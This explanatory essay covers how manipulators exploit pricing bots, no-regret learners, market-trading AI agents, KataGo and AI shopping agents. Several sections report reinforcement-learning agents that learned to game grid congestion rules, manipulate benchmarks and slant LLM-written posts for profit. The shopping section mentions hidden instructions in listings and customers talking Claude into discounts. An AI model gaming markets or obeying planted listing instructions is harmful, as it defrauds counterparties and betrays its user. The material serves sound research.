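Transactions on Ethereum, a public ledger for cryptocurrency, usually wait in a public queue before they take effect. A computer called a *validator* then adds a batch of them, known as a block, to the ledger. Bots watch the queue for large purchases. If someone is about to make a purchase that will raise a token's price, a bot can buy the token first and sell it immediately after that purchase. The bot's profit depends on the three trades appearing in the block in that order. People call profit from arranging transactions in this way *maximal extractable value* (MEV).

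In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used the bots' own strategy against them. In general terms, the scheme worked like this:

1. The brothers, who ran a validator, submitted purchases of rarely traded tokens as bait.
2. The bots calculated that they could profit by buying the same tokens first, and sent in their usual sequences of trades.
3. A bug in MEV-Boost, software that most validators use, let the brothers see these sequences before they had to commit to a block.
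4. They kept the bots' purchases, but replaced the bait with sales of tokens they already owned.

The bots had paid a high price for tokens that hardly anyone wanted, and the brothers had about $25 million. It took 12 seconds.

The bots optimised the profit they expected from each sequence, and the brothers foresaw that the bots would buy ahead of any large purchase. The bait resembles a spoofer's decoy, since the brothers never meant to complete those purchases. The switch went beyond spoofing, because it used a bug to break up a sequence that the bots' strategy depended on keeping intact. Without the switch, the bots would have profited at the brothers' expense. The attack therefore combines input spoofing with something close to intrusion, which makes it a poor example of pure adversarial Goodhart.

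Federal prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related crimes in May 2024. A jury deadlocked in November 2025, and on 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke's finding that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, and in Clarke's view the government hadn't proved one. Clarke did not decide whether the scheme was moral or broke some other law.

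FERC's staff took a very different view of JP Morgan's bids, partly because FERC polices power markets under a broad rule against manipulation. By contrast, Clarke described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*).

Clarke also compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's, in which charges over a 2022 scheme failed on similar reasoning in 2025. Eisenberg had driven up the price of a token on the trading platform Mango Markets and then borrowed against its inflated value. The platform's software lent according to the market price, which really had risen, so his scheme was much closer to momentum ignition than the brothers' bait was.

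### Which cases are proven?

| Case | What the victim optimised | What the manipulator foresaw | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum ignition | Profit from following trends | Programs buy after a rise | A higher price for shares it holds | Theory |
| Spoofing | Profit from predicting prices from waiting orders | Programs buy when buy orders pile up | A better price on a small real order | Simulation |
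| Biology book | Each seller's position relative to the other's price | Nothing (an accident) | None | Eisen's direct observation |
| Project Nessie | Staying level with Amazon's price | Which stores would follow an increase | Over $1 billion in 2016–2018 | Allegation; Amazon disputes the purpose |
| Baited bots | Profit from buying ahead of others | Bots buy ahead of the bait | About $25 million | Trial; the judge found no proof of fraud |

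The brothers' lawyers defended the trading strategy as legitimate, so the main dispute in court was whether it was a crime. The facts about Nessie are still disputed. If the allegations are true, it would be the largest example of one pricing program exploiting others and the closest to Manheim's definition, since Amazon charged the prices it posted and the rivals' programs copied them correctly.

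In every case, the victim treated someone else's price or order as a sign of what something was worth or what others were about to do. This is usually reasonable, because most people who post prices or place orders aren't trying to influence a program that monitors them. It also saves the victim from having to work out the value itself. In the spoofing simulation, the spoofer had much less opportunity to exploit the 500 traders who relied on their own valuations than the 10 who relied on the order book.

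## Can a system that learns from experience still be exploited?

A spoofer can keep fooling an order-book program with the same trick because the program's rule does not change. A program that learns from its results should be harder to exploit, since it can abandon choices that have gone badly. But many standard learning algorithms favour whichever action has the best record so far. A manipulator who knows this can influence that record, then profit while the program still relies on outdated results.

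### Regret, swap regret and the Stackelberg value

Researchers study this with a repeated game. In each of *T* rounds, the manipulator picks an action *a* and the learner picks an action *b*. The learner receives a payoff *u*(*a*, *b*) and the manipulator a payoff *v*(*a*, *b*). The learner then finds out what each of its actions would have earned in that round. Five terms are needed:

- *Regret* is the difference between what the learner's best single action would have earned over all *T* rounds and what the learner did earn: the maximum over *b* of Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *b*), minus Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*).
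- A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, whatever the manipulator does.
- A *mean-based learner* rarely picks an action with a poor record. If an action's past total is more than γ*T* behind another's, the learner picks it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.
- *Swap regret* applies the same test separately to each action the learner used. It is the maximum over π of Σ [*u*(*aₜ*, π(*bₜ*)) − *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)], where π is a rule such as "replace every Right with Middle and leave the rest alone".
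- The *Stackelberg value* is the most the manipulator can earn per round by committing to one fixed mix of actions, when the learner gives its best reply to that mix. In symbols, it is the maximum of *v*(α, *b*) over every mix α and every *b* that is a best reply to α.

The manipulator is the leader in the definition of the Stackelberg value, although a victim normally leads by fixing its decision rule first. Both can be described as leaders here, because the learner commits to a learning rule for the whole game and the manipulator can commit to a mix of actions within that game.

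Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that, under mild conditions, a manipulator that knows the learner's payoffs can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. It only has to keep playing a mix of actions close to its Stackelberg strategy until the learner settles on the best reply. Anything it earns beyond that value comes from exploiting how the learner learns.

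### A plan that earns 900 points

The following game is adapted from Deng and colleagues. Each cell gives the manipulator's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator gains only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but the learner's best reply to Down is Middle.

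The manipulator can't solve this problem with a fixed mix. If it plays Up with probability *p*, the learner's expected payoff is 1.1*p* − 1 from Left, 1 − 2*p* from Middle and 0 from Right. When *p* is below 1/2, the learner chooses Middle and the manipulator gets −2. When *p* is between 1/2 and 10/11, the learner chooses Right and the manipulator gets 2 − 4*p*, which is at most 0. When *p* is above 10/11, the learner chooses Left and the manipulator gets 0. The manipulator's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

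Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most in total so far, and the manipulator plays Up for 500 rounds, then Down for 500. The table shows the running total for each action.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Manipulator's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Left has the highest total throughout the first half. After the manipulator switches to Down, Left's 50-point lead lasts another 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, and the manipulator collects 2 points in each of the remaining 450 rounds. Middle would be a better choice for the learner in all 450, but its total still includes 500 bad rounds from the first half and only catches up as the game ends.

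The learner gained 50 points from Left, then lost them, and earned nothing from Right, so it finished with 0. No single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game, so its regret is also 0. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 point in each of the 450 rounds when the learner chose Right.

In Goodhart terms, the learner's goal is high payoffs in future rounds, and its metric is each action's total past payoff. The manipulator uses the first half of the game to make that metric misleading, although every recorded payoff is real. Linde inflated its demand-response baseline in much the same way.

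A learner that always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far is a simplification, and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that it isn't a no-regret learner. If the payoffs alternate so that the leading action always fails in the next round, the learner earns nothing, while always playing either of the two actions would earn about half the maximum.

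No-regret algorithms avoid this trap by choosing partly at random. The best-known one, *multiplicative weights*, gives each action a weight that grows with its past total and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the algorithm multiplies an action's weight by *e*^0.1 (about 1.105) for every point the action would have earned, the same plan earns the manipulator about 730 points on average instead of 900, and the learner's regret is only about 5 points over the 1,000 rounds.

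The plan depends on timing. If the manipulator played Down for another 100 rounds, the learner would move to Middle and the manipulator would lose 200 points. The manipulator also can't easily start again, because Left now trails Right by 450 points and gains only 0.1 points on it each time the manipulator plays Up. Left would need 4,500 rounds to catch up, and the manipulator would lose 2 points in each.

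### Selling to a buyer that learns

The idea of a mean-based learner comes from a study of auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. In the paper's example, which I have put in dollars, the item is worth $0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter.

 Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price brings in $300. (A price of $0.25 sells every time, $0.50 half the time and $1 a quarter of the time, so all three earn the same.)

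The seller can do better if the buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value. It gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges $1 for the other 600:

- When the item is worth $1, the buyer never loses by buying, so it always buys.
- When the item is worth $0.50, the buyer gained $0.50 from each free item and now loses $0.50 on each purchase. Buying has a positive record until the very end, so it keeps buying.
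- When the item is worth $0.25, the buyer loses $0.75 on each purchase. Its record for buying falls to zero after 200 rounds at the new price, and it stops.

The seller earns $200 in the 200 rounds when the buyer always buys and $200 in the last 400, when it buys half the time, for a total of $400. With more options and carefully timed free periods, the seller can collect almost $600, which is everything the item is worth to the buyer. Even if the buyer never bids more than the item is worth, a minimum price that falls over time earns the seller $350.

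Braverman and colleagues defend a buyer who keeps paying $1 for something worth 50 cents, because the buyer can't know whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly. They had advertising auctions in mind, where search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. They cite evidence that most advertisers on Bing bid much as no-regret learners would. But a bidder can have low regret without being mean-based, so this evidence doesn't show that the scheme would work on real advertisers.

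### Why low swap regret protects the learner

Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, the manipulator can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner chose Right, the manipulator's actions form some mix, and Right must be close to a best reply to that mix, or the learner would have high swap regret. The Stackelberg value is the most that the manipulator can earn from any mix and a best reply to it, so the manipulator can't have earned much more than that in these rounds. The same argument covers Left and Middle.

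In the worked game, the learner chose Left in 550 rounds, and the manipulator played Up in 500 of them, or 10/11, just enough to make Left a best reply. The manipulator exploited the learner in the 450 Right rounds, when it always played Down. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret starts collecting fresh data when it switches to Right, so the 500 old rounds no longer count against Middle. The learner would soon move to Middle, and the manipulator would lose 2 points a round instead of gaining 2.

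The game needs a third action for the learner because a no-regret learner with only two actions automatically has low swap regret. Such a learner could instead have played the first action throughout, played the second throughout, or exchanged the two every time. The gain from exchanging them equals the sum of the gains from the other two changes, and neither of those is large for a no-regret learner.

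A learner could also try to forget old results. In the worked game this would help, since the recent rounds would favour Middle. But *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions on each side in which forgetting fails. The learner uses gradient ascent, which has low regret over every stretch of rounds, including the most recent. The manipulator switches actions whenever the learner has settled entirely on a single action, and so earns 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

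Low swap regret can take a very long time to protect a learner. Hartline gives a game in which the learner gains only a tiny amount, say 0.001, by picking the action that denies the manipulator a full point. The Stackelberg value is 0, since the learner's best response is always that action. But for a learner designed for payoffs of up to 1, swap regret is only guaranteed to be at most 2√(*k* ln *k* / *T*) per round, where *k* is its number of actions and *T* is the number of rounds. With two actions, this bound falls to 0.001 only after about 5.5 million rounds. Until then, the guarantee alone does not stop the manipulator from earning the full point every round.

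Low swap regret is also not enough when the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as the buyer's value for the item. The buyer also needs to avoid regret about not having behaved as if the item were worth less. For instance, when the item was worth $0.50, the buyer would have kept two thirds of its early gains by stopping at round 800, as it did when the item was worth $0.25. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that takes this into account, and the seller can do no better against it than by charging the fixed price.

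A learner with a fixed budget for the whole game can't guarantee low regret against every opponent, because it can't determine whether to spend now or save for later. Fikioris and colleagues nevertheless construct a budgeted learner against which a manipulator can't gain more than a suitably adjusted Stackelberg value.

### What the manipulator has to know

The 900-point plan requires the manipulator to know the learner's payoffs, because they determine when the learner will switch. Without that knowledge, a manipulator can't be sure of earning even the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves this with two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the manipulator uses, there is some no-regret learner against which it earns less than the Stackelberg value, by a fixed amount per round, in one of the two games. If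 the manipulator knew which game it was playing, it could steer the learner in either.

This result allows for a learner whose algorithm is the worst possible for the manipulator's method. But a manipulator that knows something about the algorithm can often work out the payoffs. Suppose each side has two actions, and the learner always shifts towards the better reply to the manipulator's last mix. The manipulator can try an even mix, see which way the learner moves, and keep halving the range that contains the mix at which the learner's better reply changes. Ten tests narrow it down to about a thousandth of the original range.

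Zhang and colleagues give a similar method for a common family of algorithms called mirror ascent. If the manipulator knows the size of the learner's steps, it can play each of its own actions in turn and infer the learner's payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change. JP Morgan's test bids served a similar purpose. But in these models the manipulator sees the learner's exact probabilities, whereas a real manipulator would usually see only the learner's actions.

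### How hard is it to find the best plan?

Even a manipulator that knows everything about the learner may be unable to compute its best plan. Deng and colleagues treat planning against a mean-based learner as a steering problem. The learner's past totals define a point in a space divided into regions, and the region containing that point determines the learner's next action. The manipulator moves the point through its own actions and tries to find the most profitable path.

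*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, any efficient method for planning against multiplicative weights will, in some games, fall short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof converts a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, into a game against the learner.

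*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to manipulators that may randomise. Its games are built around a network in which some points are connected. For each point, the manipulator has one action that raises the learner's total for a matching action, and another that rewards the manipulator when the learner picks that matching action but lowers the matching action's total. If the manipulator raises the totals for two connected points, an "alarm" action that gives the manipulator nothing can end up with the highest total. To get the largest reward, the manipulator has to find a large set of points with no connections between them, which is a famously hard problem.

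The manipulator's problem is much easier in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, it can play the best reply to the learner's current probabilities. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that its total payoff then falls short of the best plan's by at most the limit on the learner's regret.

The manipulator also has less to gain in such games, because the same limit caps how much it can earn above its Stackelberg value. In rock-paper-scissors with one point at stake, that value is 0. By Hartline's bound for multiplicative weights, a manipulator could earn at most about 0.13 points per round over 1,000 rounds, and 0.004 over a million. To collect all of this surplus, the manipulator has to exploit the learner's specific update rule, according to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026).

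The hardness results don't rule out simple profitable plans like the one that earned 900 points. They concern methods that must come close to the best plan in every game, while a manipulator only needs to beat the Stackelberg value in the game it is playing. The proofs also use specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. In the worked game, the manipulator has just two actions and the learner has three. Only 1,001 plans switch from Up to Down at most once, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The best of them switches after round 500.

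Assos and colleagues list some larger classes of games that also have efficient plans: auctions, contracts, and games in which one player tries to persuade a learner by choosing what information to show it. In an auction, the seller can collect nearly the full value of the item without knowing how often the buyer holds each value, because the same schedule of free and expensive periods works for every value.

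## Do AI agents exploit others this way, and are they exploited?

A manipulator doesn't have to understand the system it exploits. JP Morgan's traders read CAISO's manual and studied its daily reports, but a program can find the same kind of tactic by trying things and repeating whatever made money. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour actions that have brought higher rewards. Several research groups have put such agents into simulated markets and rewarded them only for profit, and some of the agents learned to manipulate those markets.

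### Agents that learned to congest a grid

Zhang, Montazeri and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage Tactics in Local Markets via Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a small distribution network, the part of the grid that carries power to homes. Ten companies, called aggregators, each trade for a group of households that have their own generation. Trading happens in three steps:

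1. A day-ahead market schedules each aggregator's output. An aggregator can hold back some of its generation, but then it has to import power at a higher price.
2. The network's operator checks whether the schedules would overload a line or push the voltage outside its limits. If so, it pays aggregators to produce more or less.
3. A balancing market settles the differences between the schedules and actual output.

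Each aggregator has one learning program for the first step and another for its bids in the second. At first, the reward for the day-ahead program covered only the day-ahead market, and the program learned to offer nearly all its generation. The researchers then rewarded the day-ahead program of aggregator 5, which has a large market share, for profits in all three steps. That program began to hold back generation at certain hours.

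| Aggregator 5's average week | Separate rewards | Reward for total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market, compared with offering everything | −€5 | −€92 |
| Later steps | €662 | €1,335 |
| Total | €658 | €1,243 |

The aggregator gave up €87 a week in the first market to earn an extra €673 later. (The paper reports an average gain of €690, but its weekly totals imply €586.) In one test week, the operator bought 29.9 megawatt-hours of adjustments from aggregator 5, up from 17.8. The average price hardly changed, but the highest price doubled to €766 per megawatt-hour. This is the version of inc-dec gaming in which an owner keeps a plant out of the first market and waits for the operator to need it.

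When all ten aggregators had the new reward, their combined weekly profit rose by 41%, from €5,055 to €7,108. Zhang and colleagues call the strategy arbitrage and credit it with "enhancing overall efficiency", which is a strange way to describe holding back cheap power to sell it to an operator that now needs it more. Much of the gain also came from market power. When the researchers swapped the locations of aggregators 5 and 9, aggregator 5's extra profit fell from about €10,000 to €3,000.

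Van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements*, say that these agents learned the game without information about the others' networks or costs. The agents did bid without that information, but during training the part of each program that evaluated its bids had access to what all ten aggregators had observed and bid, which no real company could have. The designers had also given the agents a way to withhold generation and a reward that covered both markets, so the agents discovered for themselves only that withholding was profitable.

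Van der Holst and colleagues say a study by Ye and colleagues found the same result. They probably mean *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Energy Trading and Flexibility Services Provision* (2022), but that paper aims to show the economic benefits of coordination, so it is weaker support.

A newer experiment avoids the problem of shared training data. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five markets. In one of them, each agent runs a battery on a Swiss distribution network and learns only from its own results and public information. One line in the network is sometimes congested. The operator calculates how far the flow would exceed 98% of the line's rating without intervention, and pays batteries behind the line to reduce the flow by that amount. The calculation includes the charging that the batteries' owners say they have planned.

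Suppose the 98% threshold is 10 MW and households will draw 9.8 MW, so the operator has nothing to buy. If the batteries are scheduled to charge at 0.5 MW, the expected flow rises to 10.3 MW, and the operator has to buy 0.3 MW of relief from the same batteries.

The agents learned to do this. The operator needed relief in 5.0% of hours with 24 honest aggregators, and in 18.7% when learning agents replaced them. With 34 aggregators, the share rose from 4.9% to 15.4%. When the researchers made the operator ignore the charging that the agents had added, the average daily return per agent in the larger group fell from about 118 Swiss francs to 1, so almost all of the profit had come from gaming.

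Most of the agents' accepted offers stayed close to the minimum price of about 150 francs per megawatt-hour. The agents made money by increasing how much the operator bought rather than by charging more. This supports the economic models in which companies can play the inc-dec game without using market power.

The agents also missed a much bigger opportunity. When one aggregator raised its price by just 0.25% while the others stayed at the minimum, its sales over 36 days fell from 8.86 to 2.53 megawatt-hours. But its sales stayed at 2.53 even when it charged 9,900 francs per megawatt-hour, because at some hours the others couldn't supply enough. At that price, its revenue would have risen from about 1,300 francs to about 25,000. An agent that learns through small changes never discovers this, because the first small increase loses money.

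### Agents that learned to move prices

Financial benchmarks are published figures, such as an average of recent transaction prices, used in contracts to determine who owes what. Users want to know the market value, and the benchmark is their metric for it. A trader may accept losses in the market that a benchmark measures to gain on a contract tied to it.

For example, suppose a contract pays a trader $10,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. If the trader overpays for shares by $300 in total and this lifts the benchmark by 10 cents, the contract pays $1,000 and the trader is $700 ahead. The other party to the contract loses $1,000 and may never have traded in that market.

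Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated benchmark manipulation with one manipulator and many background traders, who bid by simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator either followed simple rules too or learned its strategy through reinforcement learning. It earned less in the market but much more from the benchmark. The combined surplus of all traders, including the manipulator, rose once the benchmark gains were counted, so the losses fell largely on people outside the market who held the opposite position on the benchmark.

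Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find a way to profit from trading a single asset if it had to finish with the same amount of the asset as it started with. In their model, large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones, which can make it profitable to buy gradually and sell all at once. If every order moved the price by exactly one cent, whatever its size, a trader who bought one share in each of ten rounds would pay an average of 4.5 cents above the starting price. The price would then be 10 cents above where it started, and selling all ten shares at once would bring a profit of 55 cents, before trading costs.

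The agent found profitable manipulations when prices were moderately volatile, even with limited training data. It did better than a conventional method that was given the correct form of the model but had to estimate its parameters from noisy data. The conventional method did better when volatility was low, and nothing worked when it was high. However, the model's prices have no trend to profit from, so the agent could make money only by manipulating. The result is therefore little evidence of how often an agent would manipulate if honest trading were also profitable.

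Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mizuta (2020) in which a genetic algorithm learned to push up a price and sell to trend-followers. A genetic algorithm is a program that repeatedly varies and recombines its most successful strategies. The strategy in Mizuta's experiment is essentially momentum ignition, although again only in an artificial market.

In Byrd (2025), *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, both the manipulator and the victim are AI systems. The victim trades about once a minute. It samples recent social media posts about a share, uses a language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative with a confidence score, and adds up the scores for each label. It then trades on the assumption that the price will follow the label with the highest total.

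The manipulator is a reinforcement learner that decides how many shares to trade and what sentiment to express. A second language model, from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, turns that sentiment into a post. If the victim has read two negative posts with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and a positive one with a score of 0.9, it classifies the mood as negative. One more positive post with a score of 0.9 switches the classification to positive.

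Byrd's agent learned to slant its posts in ways that increased its profit, though its only reward was the change in its portfolio's value. This is closer to input spoofing than to pure adversarial Goodhart, since the agent chose its opinions for their effect. A prompt told the language model that wrote the posts how to "feel" about the share, and the model itself did no planning.

### How tacit collusion differs

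Learning agents can also raise prices together without any agreement, which economists call *tacit collusion*. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, studied four generators that learned to bid in a seven-node grid. High profits alone don't prove collusion, so they used three tests:

- *Punishment.* If one generator starts bidding aggressively for short-term profit, the others should cut their prices for a while and then return to the old ones.
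- *Short-sightedness.* If the researchers retrain the agents with little memory and little weight on future profits, prices should fall.
- *Temptation.* A generator that breaks ranks should gain at first, but end up worse off once the others respond in kind.

In some cases the agents kept profits above the competitive level and behaved in ways consistent with collusion. In others, profits were high but the evidence of collusion was weaker. The researchers adapted the grid from one designed to allow strong collusion, so the experiment shows that collusion is possible but not how common it would be.

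In tacit collusion, each company holds back because its rivals do too, and all of them profit. Nobody turns a rival's decision rule against it. The difference shows when only one company changes its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' aggregator 5 profited from withholding power while the other nine did not use the strategy. By contrast, in a simulated British reserve market, Pan and colleagues found that a single generator could gain at most £0.08 million a day by raising its reserve price alone. If all 66 raised their prices together, they would gain £9.05 million. (The learning agents never found this.)

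According to Knowledge at Wharton, shared learning biases can also lead trading algorithms to collude, even without punishment. Collusion and exploitation can occur together. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that simulated trading algorithms found ways to collude and even to manipulate prices. If the FTC's account of Project Nessie is right, Amazon exploited its rivals' matching rules, but the rivals profited too.

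### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known example of an exploited AI system is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its goal is to win, and it chooses moves largely by using a metric, its estimate of its chance of winning from each position.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save.

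The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

This is a pure case of adversarial Goodhart. Every move was legal and the whole board was visible to KataGo, but the attacker steered the game towards positions where KataGo's estimate was badly wrong. In Manheim's example, a chess program does the same by picking the openings its rival plays worst. In zero-sum games such as Go, theory limits how much a manipulator can gain from a no-regret learner. That limit didn't apply here because the copy of KataGo was frozen and never learned from its losses.

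Retraining helped less than one might expect. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They blocked some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers trained it on examples of the trap | 91% |
| Researchers trained it against a series of new attackers | 81% |
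| Researchers replaced its network with a different type | 78% |

The defenders could remove a weakness they had seen, but once the program stopped changing, the attackers could search it for another.

### Shopping agents with predictable habits

An AI shopping agent's goal is to find what its user would most like to buy. Its metric is harder to describe than KataGo's, because a language model doesn't usually calculate an explicit score for each product. But sellers can run the same model many times and see what makes it choose one product over another.

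*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as shoppers in a mock online shop, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose ones the platform endorsed. When another AI agent made small changes to a seller's product description, the seller's market share sometimes rose substantially, even though the product hadn't changed.

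Whether such a rewrite is manipulation depends on what it changes. Adding a true fact that the buyer cares about helps the agent make a better choice. If the rewrite only uses wording that the model tends to favour, the seller gains from the mismatch between what the model favours and what the buyer wants.

Speed can matter even more than wording. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft had AI agents shop for customers and negotiate with businesses' agents. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A business that knows this can spend its money on replying quickly instead of improving what it sells, even if its offer is completely honest.

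Hidden instructions are a different kind of attack. A seller might put instructions in a listing for the shopping agent to ignore its user and buy the product. If the agent obeys, the seller has replaced the agent's standards rather than made the product look better by them. In Manheim's scheme, this is closer to goal co-option. An agent that never obeyed instructions in a listing would be immune to this attack, but it could still prefer the top row or the fastest reply.

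*Project Vend* (2025) describes a small, real shop that Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run in its San Francisco office in the spring of 2025. Employees talked the model into handing out discount codes, and it gave some items away. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. This fits adversarial Goodhart only loosely, because the customers exploited a predictable disposition rather than a metric.

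### How far do these results carry over?

Markets like those in the grid simulations already exist. Van der Holst and colleagues note that the Netherlands and the United Kingdom run redispatch markets in their distribution networks, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou write that companies are increasingly experimenting with learning-based bidding. People have also played the inc-dec game for profit in real markets. Judging by the simulations, a company could end up playing it without anyone deciding to.

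But learning the game on a live market would be slow. Zhang and colleagues' agents trained for 5,000 simulated weeks, or about 96 years of trading. A real company would have to do most of the training on a model of the network, and building that model would require much of the information that the agents supposedly did not need. The agent in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment needed much less data, but its market was far simpler.

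The simulated networks also have more sellers than real ones. Van der Holst and colleagues think a Dutch medium-voltage network is unlikely to have more than one company selling redispatch at present. A single seller would face less competition than the battery agents did, so market power would probably be a bigger part of the problem.

The effect of many companies using such agents is hard to predict. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), AI traders made less money when many of them interacted, because each one's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. Some strategies also stop working once they become popular. In Pan and colleagues' simulation of 1,200 households, a single household could earn €1.13 a day by charging its battery at noon and selling in the evening, but the strategy lost money once about 240 households used it. In Zhang and colleagues' network,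 by contrast, total profits were highest when all ten aggregators withheld power.

Pan and colleagues warn against treating their agents' behaviour as a prediction of what real companies would do. Real companies could exploit the rules more than the agents did, or less. The agents overlooked the 9,900-franc offer because they learned through small changes, but a person who understood the rules, or a language model that could read them, might think of trying a very high price. None of these grid experiments tested a language model.

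The evidence that AI systems can be exploited needs less extrapolation. People use KataGo, and Anthropic's shop lost real money. The shopping experiments used mock shops, but they tested commercial models. Newer models have replaced those and may have different tendencies. A seller could measure a model's tendencies before changing any listings, because it can often buy access to the same model that its customers use.

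## When is this kind of manipulation possible?

The successful manipulations described so far have five conditions in common. One is that the manipulator finds out how the victim decides, as JP Morgan did with its trial bids and as a seller does when it tests a shopping agent before rewriting its listings. When an attempt failed or would not have been worthwhile, at least one of the five conditions was missing.

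1. *The manipulator can predict the decision rule.* JP Morgan lost $139,000 in a day in the Midwest because the grid operator there did not pay a top-up that the bank was counting on.
2. *The manipulator can influence an input to the decision or the state of the world.* Closing a plant raises the price from $60 to $200 if the next plant costs $200, but only to $61 if the next plant costs $61.
3. *The manipulator gains from the changed decision.* A power company that has already sold its output at a fixed price loses money by closing a plant.
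4. *The manipulator acts before the victim can correct itself.* JP Morgan's scheme in Michigan failed because a human operator overrode the software in time. KataGo's attacker had no such problem, because the copy it played never learned.
5. *The metric omits something the manipulator can change.* The day-ahead auctions in much of Europe ignore the power lines inside a zone. Holmberg points out that other omissions allow the same game. For example, some plants have heavy spinning machinery that steadies the grid. If the auction ignores this and schedules too much power from plants without it, those plants can sell day-ahead and buy back more cheaply later.

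The omission is harder to see when a company closes a plant, because grid software with locational prices does include the main lines. But the software treats the list of available plants as fixed, even though the company helps decide which plants are on it. Manheim makes this kind of gap part of the definition of adversarial optimisation, which can occur when the victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system.

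### Why a little manipulation usually pays

Suppose a power company has a contract that pays it the market price on 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). Each MWh it withholds from the market raises the price by $0.10, so the contract pays an extra $100. Withholding *q* MWh costs the company 0.25*q*² dollars in lost profit. The first MWh withheld costs little because the company starts by cutting output that barely breaks even. Each additional MWh costs more because the company has to cut more profitable output.

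| MWh withheld | Gain on the contract | Cost | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0.25 | $99.75 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $25 | $975 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 200 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 400 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

The net profit is 100*q* − 0.25*q*². It is highest when one more MWh would cost as much as it brings in, so 0.5*q* = 100 and *q* = 200.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If the company's stake is *S*, its influence on the price is *k* per unit and its cost is *cq*², the best *q* is *Sk*/2*c* and the net profit is (*Sk*)²/4*c*. Halving the stake or the influence cuts the profit to a quarter, but the best *q* is zero only if one of them is zero.

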